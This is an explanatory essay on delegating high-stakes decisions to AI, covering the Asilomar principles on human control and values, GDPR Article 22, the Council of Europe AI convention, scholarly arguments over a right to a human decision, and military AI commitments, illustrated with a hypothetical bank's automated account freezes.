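# Delegating high-stakes decisions to AI: human control, human rights and how compliance is shown

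## The two principles and the terms they use

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Delegation means having an AI system make a decision, or influence it so strongly that the system's output usually determines the outcome. A decision is high-stakes when it can seriously affect a person's life, liberty, health, income, housing or access to essential services. In 2017, a conference of researchers and industry figures adopted two short principles on how people should handle such delegation.

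Both principles come from the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 coordinated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Principle 16, on human control, is that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in order "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". Principle 11, on human values, is that people should design and operate AI systems to be "compatible with ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity".

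Staff at the Future of Life Institute condensed the views in published reports on AI into a draft list of principles and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. At the conference, small groups revised the wording, sometimes producing competing versions of a principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). More than 100 people attended, from 5 to 8 January 2017, and 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others later signed the principles, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles* reports that California endorsed the list in 2018. The 90% figure is good evidence of agreement among the participants, who were mostly leaders from academia and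 industry, but poor evidence of what anyone else thought. Participants could also have agreed on the wording of a principle while interpreting it differently.

Principle 16 leaves a lot of room for delegation because it doesn't list any decisions that humans must keep. The other principles don't rule out delegating even court judgments. Principle 8 requires only that an autonomous system involved in judging provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The principles also don't rule out machines that choose whom to kill, since principle 18 opposes only an arms race in such weapons. The Future of Life Institute published a separate pledge in 2018 whose signatories agreed that people should never let a machine decide whether to kill someone. Principle 16 also doesn't say how well informed the choice to delegate must be or require anyone to review it later.

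Principle 11 is loose in a different way, because compatibility with "ideals" is an easier test to pass than compliance with a right that a court can enforce. The word "fairness" does not appear in it either, but the word "rights" covers fair treatment, because most legal systems recognise rights to equality and freedom from discrimination.

### Choosing to delegate and deciding each case

Principle 16 states that humans choose whether to hand a kind of decision to a machine. Readers often take it to mean that a human also makes each decision, but the wording doesn't include that claim.

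The difference surfaced within a year of the conference, when Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, interviewed researchers about the principle. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, found it hard to see what would violate it, since humans create AI and have in some sense delegated every decision it makes. In practice, Greene thought, the principle is about consciously choosing which decisions machines make. The operator of a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has accepted that the machine will. But John Havens, who then directed an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said that until systems can show that leaving humans out altogether is beneficial more often than not, "humans need to be in the loop". Greene's reading is closer to the text, while Havens was giving a view about what humans ought to choose.

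In a hypothetical example, a bank's monitoring software flags 50,000 accounts a year for possible fraud, or about 200 every working day. The bank must decide whether a model may freeze these accounts. A freeze can stop a thief from emptying an account, but the decision is high-stakes because it can also stop an innocent customer from paying the rent.

Suppose the bank's directors study the model, set the score above which it acts, and vote to let it freeze accounts without a human reviewing or deciding individual cases. This fully automatic arrangement satisfies principle 16 because humans chose whether and how to delegate, in pursuit of an objective that humans picked.

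Suppose instead that the bank buys the model as an aid, and an analyst must approve every freeze. The queue grows, the analysts get used to the scores, and after a year they approve nearly everything the model proposes. A human still signs each decision, but the model's output usually determines it. This is delegation by the definition above, even though nobody at the bank chose it. Under principle 16, this arrangement is arguably worse than the first, although its records show a human decision on every account.

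Greene also asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" This difficulty matters more as systems take on broader tasks. An employee told to sort out a problem knows not to break the law or spend all the company's money on it, even if the manager doesn't say so. If a model can only freeze an account or leave it alone, the directors can know fairly well what they have delegated. If they told a more flexible system to reduce fraud losses by whatever means it found, they would still have chosen to delegate, but they would know much less about what they had delegated.

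Three terms describe people's role once a system is running. With a human in the loop, a person must act on each case before the decision takes effect, as when a navigation app proposes several routes and waits for the driver to pick one. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a car steers itself along a motorway while the driver stays ready to take the wheel. With a human over the loop, people set the system's rules and review its overall results, not single cases, much as someone sets a thermostat and looks at the heating bill at the end of the month.

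At the bank, an analyst in the loop approves each freeze before it happens. An analyst on the loop watches freezes appear on a screen and can lift them, but the account is already frozen by then, so a rent payment may fail in the meantime. A committee over the loop sets the threshold and reads a monthly count of mistaken freezes. Meaningful human involvement, a term from data protection law, means participation by a person who understands the case, can change the outcome and uses that power before the decision takes effect. Watching and correcting afterwards doesn't meet this definition, and neither does approving a freeze in the loop without understanding the case.

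Speed and attention also limit which arrangement is possible. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, pointed out to Conn that people are too slow to control events such as algorithmic trades as they happen. Havens worried that someone watching a system that works 99% of the time will stop paying attention. A bank with 200 flags a day works much more slowly than a stock exchange, so it can choose among all three arrangements, though it cannot assume that each will work as designed.

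### Which humans choose

"Humans" in principle 16 could mean at least five different parties, and they control different things.

| Who | What they can choose | In the bank case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | What the system can do, and which settings a buyer can change | A software firm builds the model with or without an option to hold a freeze for review |
| Deployer | Whether to use the system, for which decisions and within what limits | The bank's directors permit automatic freezes or refuse them |
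| Reviewer | The outcome of a single case | An analyst rejects a proposed freeze |
| Affected person | Whether to accept an automated decision, where law or contract gives that option | A customer asks for a person to decide |
| The public | Which delegations are lawful, and on what conditions | A parliament restricts automatic freezes |

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider" for the party that develops a system or places it on the market, and "deployer" for the party that uses it under its own authority. The reviewer is the person assigned to check the system's outputs and overturn them where needed. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change an output. Overrides give reviewers real power, but only within an arrangement that someone else chose, so a bank that points to its analysts' overrides has not yet shown who decided to delegate decisions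 to the system or why.

Read literally, principle 16 is satisfied if any of the five makes the choice. The software firm and the bank can decide everything without telling the customers, who are harmed by a wrongful freeze. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems* makes a broader form of this complaint. It argues that without transparency, the public has to trust "technology elites" both to follow the principles and to resolve their ambiguities reasonably, and that history has many examples of such trust going wrong. The Future of Life Institute has since given the public a more explicit role, at least for the most extreme case. Its 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

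It is not practical to hold a vote on every use of an ordinary system like the bank's. The deployer is the natural party to make the choice, because it knows what the decision is for, how it affects people, and what staff it has to check the results. Others can also hold the deployer to account. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Conn that the right amount of human control depends on the decision, but that without it "it could be unclear who's responsible". Naming the deployer as the one that chose partly resolves this, but gives the affected person no say. Legislators had begun to address that gap four decades earlier.

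### From the French law of 1978 to a treaty

France adopted a law on computing, files and liberties in the winter of 1977–78, when people worried about mainframes and government records. Its definitive text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens with something close to both Asilomar principles. Article 1 says that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. Article 2 limits delegation, most strictly for courts. A court decision that involves judging someone's behaviour may not rest on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of that kind may use such processing, but not as its only basis. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when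 the results are used against them.

Later summaries tend to blur the two halves of Article 2. For example, Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the law barred courts from relying "solely" on automated processing, but the actual rule for courts was stricter. It was also stricter than anything in the 2017 list, where an auditable explanation is enough. The law would probably have prohibited the bank directors' fully automatic arrangement, provided that a fraud score counts as a definition of the customer's profile. It is less clear whether the law would have prohibited the arrangement in which analysts approve everything.

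The European Union took up the idea in its 1995 data protection directive. Article 15, in the text that Better Regulation reproduces, required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or otherwise significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It had exceptions, including one for contracts, so Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, called it a qualified right. Unlike the French article, which was a prohibition on institutions, the directive gave a right to the affected person. Article 15's successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's current data protection law.

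By the late 2010s, companies, governments and campaign groups were publishing many sets of AI principles. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld, Achten and colleagues compared 36 of these documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. Human control of technology, the idea behind principle 16, appeared in 69% of the documents, as did the promotion of human values. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all of them. These counts don't show whether the organisations meant the same thing by an idea or acted on it.

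Governments took up the ideas from conference lists in two intergovernmental texts, neither of which is legally binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. They combine respect for human rights and democratic values with safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", which a 2024 revision changed to human agency and oversight. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 that is clearer than Asilomar on the point principle 16 leaves open. Under the recommendation, humans may choose to cede control in limited contexts, but they keep that choice and ultimate responsibility. As a rule, they should not cede life and death decisions.

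The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, went further and drafted a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe lists human dignity, individual autonomy, equality and non-discrimination among its fundamental principles. States that join must ensure that people get enough information to challenge decisions made by an AI system or "based substantially" on one. This wording covers more than the 1995 term "solely", and would plausibly apply to the bank whose analysts approve nearly everything. However, it guarantees only information and a way to complain, not a human decision. States must also assess risks to human rights repeatedly, and their authorities may ban particular uses.

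The convention is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three required member-state ratifications were still missing. Even after the convention enters into force, its effect on a private bank will depend on where the bank operates, because each party chooses how to cover private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while the EU will do so through its AI Act.

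### When the two principles conflict

More human control often means better protection of human rights, as most of these texts seem to assume, but people also make biased, tired and inconsistent decisions, and a machine may do better. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, observe that machines can analyse far more information than people can, so automated decisions can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer. This is a claim about what is possible, so whether a given system is fairer than the people it would replace still has to be measured. They add that the potential benefits of automation appear to conflict with the approach of EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

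Suppose the bank has measured error rates for 1,000 innocent flagged customers from a northern district and 1,000 from a southern one. Analysts working alone would wrongly freeze the accounts of 80 northerners and 40 southerners, while the model would wrongly freeze 50 in each district. If the bank insists on having an analyst decide every case for the sake of human control, 120 innocent people will lose access to their money instead of 100, and northerners will be wrongly frozen out at twice the rate of southerners.

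The two principles conflict most clearly if principle 16 is read as requiring a human decision in each case. Its actual wording allows the bank to choose the model, so the bank can meet both principles. But the bank can also meet principle 16 without meeting the other, because its directors are free to choose badly. If they distrust the model and keep the analysts, they exercise the control that principle 16 gives them, and innocent northerners are harmed as a result. They also exercise that control if they hand the task to a model with worse disparities than the analysts'.

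Principle 11 alone does not settle the matter either. The model is better overall, but ten more southerners suffer a wrongful freeze than under the analysts, and they could reasonably ask why they should be made worse off to even things out. The principle also refers to "dignity". If respecting a person's dignity means that another person must consider their case before doing them serious harm, the model's better figures do not meet that requirement, and principle 11 supports arguments both for and against using the model.

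## Arguments about which decisions humans should keep

Principle 16 permits people to delegate any decision, so the bank's directors need another reason to keep this one. Writers have argued about such reasons since the 1970s, and they disagree mainly about who should hold the power. Some would reserve certain decisions for a person, however accurate machines become. Others would give each decision to the person or machine that makes it better. Others would rely on institutions that can justify, audit and stop a system, and still others would let the affected person choose.

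### Decisions that belong to people

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was dismayed when some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that what computers can do and what people ought to let them do are separate questions. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this missed the point, because computers should not replace people in work that calls for respect, understanding or love, however much the software improved.

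Later writers have given more specific grounds, one of which is dignity. On this view, a person facing serious harm deserves the attention of whoever is about to inflict it, and withholding that attention treats them like an object. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006. As Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision*, the court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down hijacked planes in certain circumstances, because the state may not treat people as objects. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) applies the idea of dignity to ordinary services. It proposes that people keep the "final say or review" over credit approval, healthcare, employment and access to essential services, rather than leaving these entirely to automated systems.

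Another argument for keeping some decisions with humans is that they can show mercy. If the bank's rules call for freezing a flagged customer's account, a model that applies the rules would freeze it, but an analyst who learns that the customer is in hospital might leave it open for a day.

Another argument for keeping a decision with humans is answerability, which means that someone must explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. A language model can produce an explanation, but it has no job or reputation to lose. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in the US state of Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. Every ruling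 therefore has a referee's signature, but a referee who spent five minutes on a claim may be able to say little about why it failed. Only disagreement leads to an investigation, which may discourage referees from disagreeing. The signature is therefore weak evidence that the referee judged the claim, which anyone who values answerability should want.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined whether these grounds and others could justify a general right to have a human make the state's decisions, and found none of them sufficient. Huq doubts that people treat others with more dignity than machines do. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone within minutes, dislike them and discuss their failings in front of strangers, so an impersonal machine could be less humiliating.

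That may well be true, but it answers only one version of the argument. If dignity means not feeling humiliated, researchers could survey people, and some would surely prefer the machine. If it means that an official owes you attention before harming you, the hurried official has failed in that duty, and the remedy is to give officials more time per case. Huq partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that legal examples probably can't refute someone who holds that a state is legitimate only if people take part personally, and replying only that the idea is not compelling.

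Huq argues that nobody has a right to mercy, since mercy is by definition discretionary. A defender could reply that people want to come before someone who is able to show mercy, whether or not that person does. This is a reason to keep a person with the power to relax the result, but it doesn't require that person to decide first. Huq notes that officials can sometimes exercise mercy after an algorithm has classified someone, and the analyst could lift the hospital patient's freeze an hour after the model imposed it.

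A more damaging argument is that having a person check a good machine may increase the total number of errors across everyone's cases, because reviewers overturn correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Huq calls such a step "undue process" and gives an example from American criminal law. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and racial disparities also grew. This is good evidence that discretion makes outcomes less consistent, but weaker evidence that it increases errors, because there is no list of correct sentences to compare with.

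Shany (2023) defends a new human right to a human decision by comparing the case for it with the arguments people made for earlier human rights when those were new. If states usually come to recognise rights through such arguments, it matters less that Huq could not derive this one from first principles.

Huq does keep some decisions away from machines. A machine-learning tool needs many past cases and a measurable result to predict, and Huq saw no prospect of machines handling decisions with an ethical element. But these limits are technical, and they have shifted since 2020. Huq was writing about tools that produce scores, whereas language models now draft whole rulings with reasons, as in Nevada. The argument that judges should keep sentencing because machines reason badly about ethics would no longer hold if machines came to reason well. Weizenbaum would still leave sentencing to judges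 in that case, and data on accuracy could not settle that disagreement.

### Whoever decides better should decide

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has argued in papers such as *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that human judgment suffers from both bias and noise, meaning unwanted variation, as when two officials treat identical cases differently. A scoring model gives the same answer to the same inputs, which removes the noise, and its owners can test it for bias. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses Huq's article in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review) and argues that if machines do better on the dimensions that matter, this is at least a provisional reason against a right to a worse decision by a person. Coglianese adds that some claimants now wait years for a human ruling, and expects that people may one day demand a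 right to a machine's decision.

Flint, Michigan, shows how strong the case for delegating a decision to AI can be. The city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, as Huq describes, the city gave up the tool under community pressure and returned to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Everyone in Flint wanted the defective pipes found, and a crew could check each prediction by digging, so it is hard to see how residents benefited from having people choose where to dig.

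*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) criticises the common premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must improve on them. It argues that decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral considerations. The difficulty for Sunstein and Coglianese is that a decision can only be better by some measure, and a score usually measures only part of what a good decision would take into account.

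Suppose the bank's data team proposes a lower threshold, so that the model freezes more accounts. In a typical month this would stop 40 more thefts averaging €500, reducing fraud losses by €20,000, but it would also wrongly freeze the accounts of 30 more customers. The change is better overall only if the average wrongful freeze does less than about €667 of harm (€20,000 ÷ 30). The lower threshold is clearly better if a freeze usually means an embarrassing moment at a supermarket till, but it may be worse if a freeze often means a missed rent payment and a dispute with a landlord. The model can't determine how much harm a freeze does, and the bank has an interest in a low estimate, because it refunds many stolen sums itself while customers bear most of the harm from a freeze.

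Coglianese's standard for "better" includes more than accuracy. Following Huq, Coglianese wants a well-calibrated system that also respects due process, privacy and equality, and leaves fundamental value choices to people. This answers the objection that the standard considers only error rates, but it adds values that have no common scale. Even for equality alone, somebody has to choose which measure the system should satisfy, because researchers have proved that several common measures of equal error rates almost never hold at once. Value choices are also often easy to miss in a system's settings. A threshold looks like a technical detail, and the bank's directors might approve it without noticing that they had set the cost of a wrongful freeze at less than €667.

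Huq points out that people have to specify a model's goal fully before it can work, while a human official can apply a vague standard and adjust its meaning as unfamiliar cases arise. This flexibility is useful when lawmakers don't know exactly what they want, but it also causes much of the noise Sunstein describes.

Those who favor automation because it improves decisions can still argue that refusing to automate also harms people. Langford (2020) asks critics of automated public decisions to weigh machine failure against human failure and to provide evidence. At the bank, keeping the analysts would freeze the accounts of 120 innocent customers instead of 100. The argument succeeds once someone with the authority to set the goal has done so openly, including how much each kind of mistake counts, but it doesn't establish who should have that authority.

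### Control by institutions

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Crick's (2026) summary in *Human rights in the loop*, Green found that these policies often assume people can do oversight work that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. Green would put the main burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

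Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, also focuses on the organisation rather than the reviewer. In Crick's account, Laux argued in a 2024 article that competence, information, incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is real or ceremonial. Crick also quotes a British parliamentary committee on human rights, which similarly concluded in September 2026 that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough.

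Human control over automated systems can operate at several speeds. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, gives the example of aviation, where automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change plans by the hour, and managers use recorded engine data to schedule maintenance by the week. Nobody approves each engine adjustment, but few people would say that airlines have lost control of their engines. Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation, which contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and excessive human control, such as when a driver follows another car too closely.

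If control doesn't require a person to be involved in each case, it needs some other test. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed one in 2018 for "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners introduced in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the test to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines, called tracking and tracing.

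Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant people's reasons for wanting it to act or hold back. Suppose a bank customer with a new phone sends €4,800 to someone the account has never paid before, and the model freezes the account. The bank's call centre then reaches the customer, confirms her identity and learns that the money is a deposit on a flat. The directors' reason for the freeze no longer applies, so a system that tracks their reasons would receive the result of the call and lift the freeze. A system with no way to take the call into account would leave the freeze in place and so fail to track their reasons, even if its original score was sensible.

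Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. The head of fraud would satisfy this condition if they chose the threshold knowing that the model ignores phone checks, and accepted responsibility for wrongful freezes. But if the software firm's engineers understand the model and know nothing about the bank's customers, while the head of fraud knows the customers and takes the scores on trust, the freeze can't be traced to anyone, because no one understands both the model and the customers.

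A fully automatic system can satisfy both conditions, and an analyst who approves each freeze in a few seconds doesn't help with either. Meaningful human control is therefore a different standard from meaningful human involvement, which requires a person to be involved in the case before the decision takes effect. Meaningful human control is also harder to apply. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a bank's model ought to track the reasons of the directors, who want to limit losses, or those of the customer, who wants to pay for the flat.

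The main worry about institutional control is that a system can work well overall and still fail one person. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious employee looked into it. Huq, who prefers audits of whole systems to human review of single cases, argues that any system makes some mistakes, so the question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed. This is a reasonable way to run a housing agency, but it would have left Taylor without assistance if the audit had found an acceptable error rate.

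In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) respond to this gap by arguing for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They present it as an addition to system-wide rules, and supporters of institutional control can accept it without giving up much. The bank could audit its model every month and still have a person answer calls from customers whose accounts are frozen.

Institutions can also fail to restrain themselves. A bank that justifies, audits and can switch off its own model has little reason to find fault with it. Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased, using devices from democratic government such as limited terms, collective decisions and review by courts. These precautions are sensible, but they cost money, and a small bank may struggle to staff an independent committee for every model it uses.

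### Choice by the affected person

People want different things from a decision-maker. Some would rather not explain their debts to a stranger, while others can't bear to argue with software. If each person can choose, no one has to decide for everyone whether dignity requires a human being. The White House took this approach in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative", though, as Coglianese notes, only "where appropriate".

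*The right to human decision* separates a right to opt out of machine decisions from two other rights that governments have proposed under the same name: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, and a right to have machines excluded from certain decisions. Only the opt-out gives the affected person a say in who makes the initial decision.

A choice means little if refusing means losing a service the person needs. Someone who needs a bank account to receive wages and pay rent can't simply do without one. If every bank's terms require customers to accept automatic freezes, a signature shows only that the customer wanted an account. European law also allows some solely automated decisions without consent. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists three exceptions to the EU's restriction on such decisions: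 the person's consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law.

Customers who are free to opt out of the model can still choose badly. Given the bank's error rates, opting out would slightly lower an innocent southern customer's risk of a wrongful freeze but raise an innocent northern customer's from 5% to 8%, and hardly any customer would know this unless the bank published it. An opt-out could also help a thief who has taken over an account, because the thief would prefer a slower human check to an instant freeze.

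The bank could deal with most of this. It could let customers choose when they open an account and delay any later change by a week, so that a thief gains nothing by switching. It could charge the same for both routes and publish the error rates for each. If 30% of flagged customers had opted out, analysts would review 60 of the day's 200 flags. At 15 minutes each, that would take 15 hours, or about two full-time staff. A large bank that claims it can't afford a human alternative should have to show figures like these.

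Where no workable alternative exists, as with emergency services, people with a right to choose who makes a decision can in practice only object afterwards. UK law has moved some way in this direction. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), it now permits most solely automated decisions by default, as long as the organisation provides safeguards, including information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. These safeguards protect people against some mistakes, but people can no longer choose who makes the decision.

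### Decisions already reserved for humans

Governments have gone further in reserving decisions for people with weapons than in any other area. Part of the reason is the gravity of killing. Huq also mentions a more practical reason, which is that automation makes a power easier to use, so those who hold it tend to use it more. Huq thinks there could plausibly be an obligation to keep a person in the loop if doing so led to fewer drone strikes without seriously harming a war effort. This argument does not depend on the person choosing targets better than the machine.

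The commitments on nuclear weapons are political statements. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress wrote that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself" and urged President Donald Trump to secure a commitment from Xi on launch decisions, as The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports.

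Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two months later and reached a broader understanding. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that humans should be involved in any military decision made by superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. Bessent also said that such a system "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which is a narrower limit because it covers only major actions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

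These statements are easier to make than a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It also judges that cooperation on AI has already reduced nuclear risks modestly outside traditional arms control. But a promise that a human will order any launch doesn't cover who or what advises that human. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles might do little more than confirm it. The 2022 American wording partly addresses this by including "informing" the decision.

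Governments have also talked for years about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human oversight, but they have not opened negotiations on a treaty. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. The agreement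 does not settle whether the eventual rules will be binding.

Three days later Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". Spoljaric leads the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules, but no state had to accept any in November. Reserving weapons decisions for humans is therefore a widespread opinion rather than a settled rule. That opinion has unusually broad support for nuclear launch. Weizenbaum's followers would object on principle to handing mass killing to a machine. Someone who only wants the better decider can't tell whether the machine is better, because there are no nuclear wars to learn from. An institution also can't audit or stop a launch after the fact.

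### Questions for sorting decisions

Liu and Xu sort tasks by risk. They would give AI full authority over routine, low-risk work, require human supervision of its proposals at moderate risk, and restrict it to a supporting role at high risk, as in surgery or weapons. This is a reasonable start, but risk alone sorts some decisions badly. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian is making a life-and-death decision, and hardly anyone wants it to wait for the driver. The arguments above suggest five questions, to take in order:

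1. Would the decision deliberately kill someone, or cause harm on a scale that nobody could repair? If so, never delegate it.
2. Does it settle what the goal should be, or hold someone to blame for a past act? If so, never delegate it, though AI may help to prepare the material.
3. Can people check the system's results against what turned out to be true, and are those results at least as good as the ones it would replace? If not, don't delegate yet.
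4. Can an affected person discover a mistake, contest it and have it corrected before serious harm follows? If not, delegate only with review of each case before the harm can occur.
5. Does a named person or body understand the system well enough to answer for it, and have the power to stop it? If not, don't delegate yet. If so, and the decision has passed the other four, delegate it.

The part of the second question about blame is the most open to dispute. It draws on Huq's distinction between predicting and holding someone responsible. Suppose the bank closes a customer's account for fraud because people with similar payments are usually fraudsters. The customer could have behaved honestly throughout and still lost the account, so the punishment gives nobody a reason to be honest. A temporary freeze only guards against a risk, so statistics are a fair basis for it. Huq doubts that the distinction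 supports a general right to a human decision, partly because machines can use individual evidence too. Someone who cares only about whether a human or a machine decides better would drop the part about blame.

On the fourth question, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) is stricter. It doubts that decision-makers should automate a decision at all if they can't give people enough support to contest it.

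The four positions would sort the bank's automatic freezes as follows.

| Who should hold the power | Verdict on automatic freezes | Reason | What could change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person, on each case | Never delegate; the model may only advise | A freeze can cut someone off from an essential service | Very little, and certainly not better accuracy |
| Whoever decides better | Delegate | The model wrongly freezes 100 innocent customers, the analysts 120 | Evidence that it misses more thefts, or a different price on wrongful freezes |
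| An accountable institution | Delegate, with review of the system's overall results | The bank can justify, audit and stop the model | A failed audit, or nobody who understands the model |
| The affected customer | Delegate for those who accept; an analyst decides for the rest | Customers want different things | No genuine alternative for those who refuse |

Under the five questions, a person should decide whether to close an account for fraud, because closing it blames the customer. Freezing an account passes the first two questions, and the bank can investigate afterwards to learn which freezes were mistakes. But a freeze fails the fourth question if the customer's rent is due that afternoon, so it needs review.

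The bank could bring the positions closer together by splitting the decision in two. The model would freeze an account for at most two hours, and the account would then reopen unless an analyst had reviewed the case and decided to extend the freeze. At 15 minutes a case, 200 flags take 50 hours of work a day, or about seven analysts. People who want whoever decides better to make the decision would object that the analysts bring back some of the errors the model had avoided, particularly in the northern district. People who believe a person must consider the case before any serious harm occurs would still object, because a customer's rent payment could fail during the two hours.

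## When the law treats a decision as automated

EU law limits which of these arrangements a bank can use. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a bank must comply even if no customer objects.

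The prohibition has exceptions, so the bank's lawyers would have to answer five questions. Is there a decision? Is it solely automated? Is its effect legal or similarly significant? Does an exception apply? If so, which safeguards must the bank provide?

### The five questions in Article 22

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The United Kingdom's version of the law uses the same term, and the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets it broadly. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, describes a decision as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A system that only applies a rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, doesn't make a decision of its own. The bank's directors also set a rule when they choose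 the score above which the model acts. But the score is an evaluation of the customer that no director made, so the freeze is the system's decision.

Article 22 does not specify how much human involvement is enough. EU regulators' 2018 guidance requires the involvement to be more than a token gesture and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

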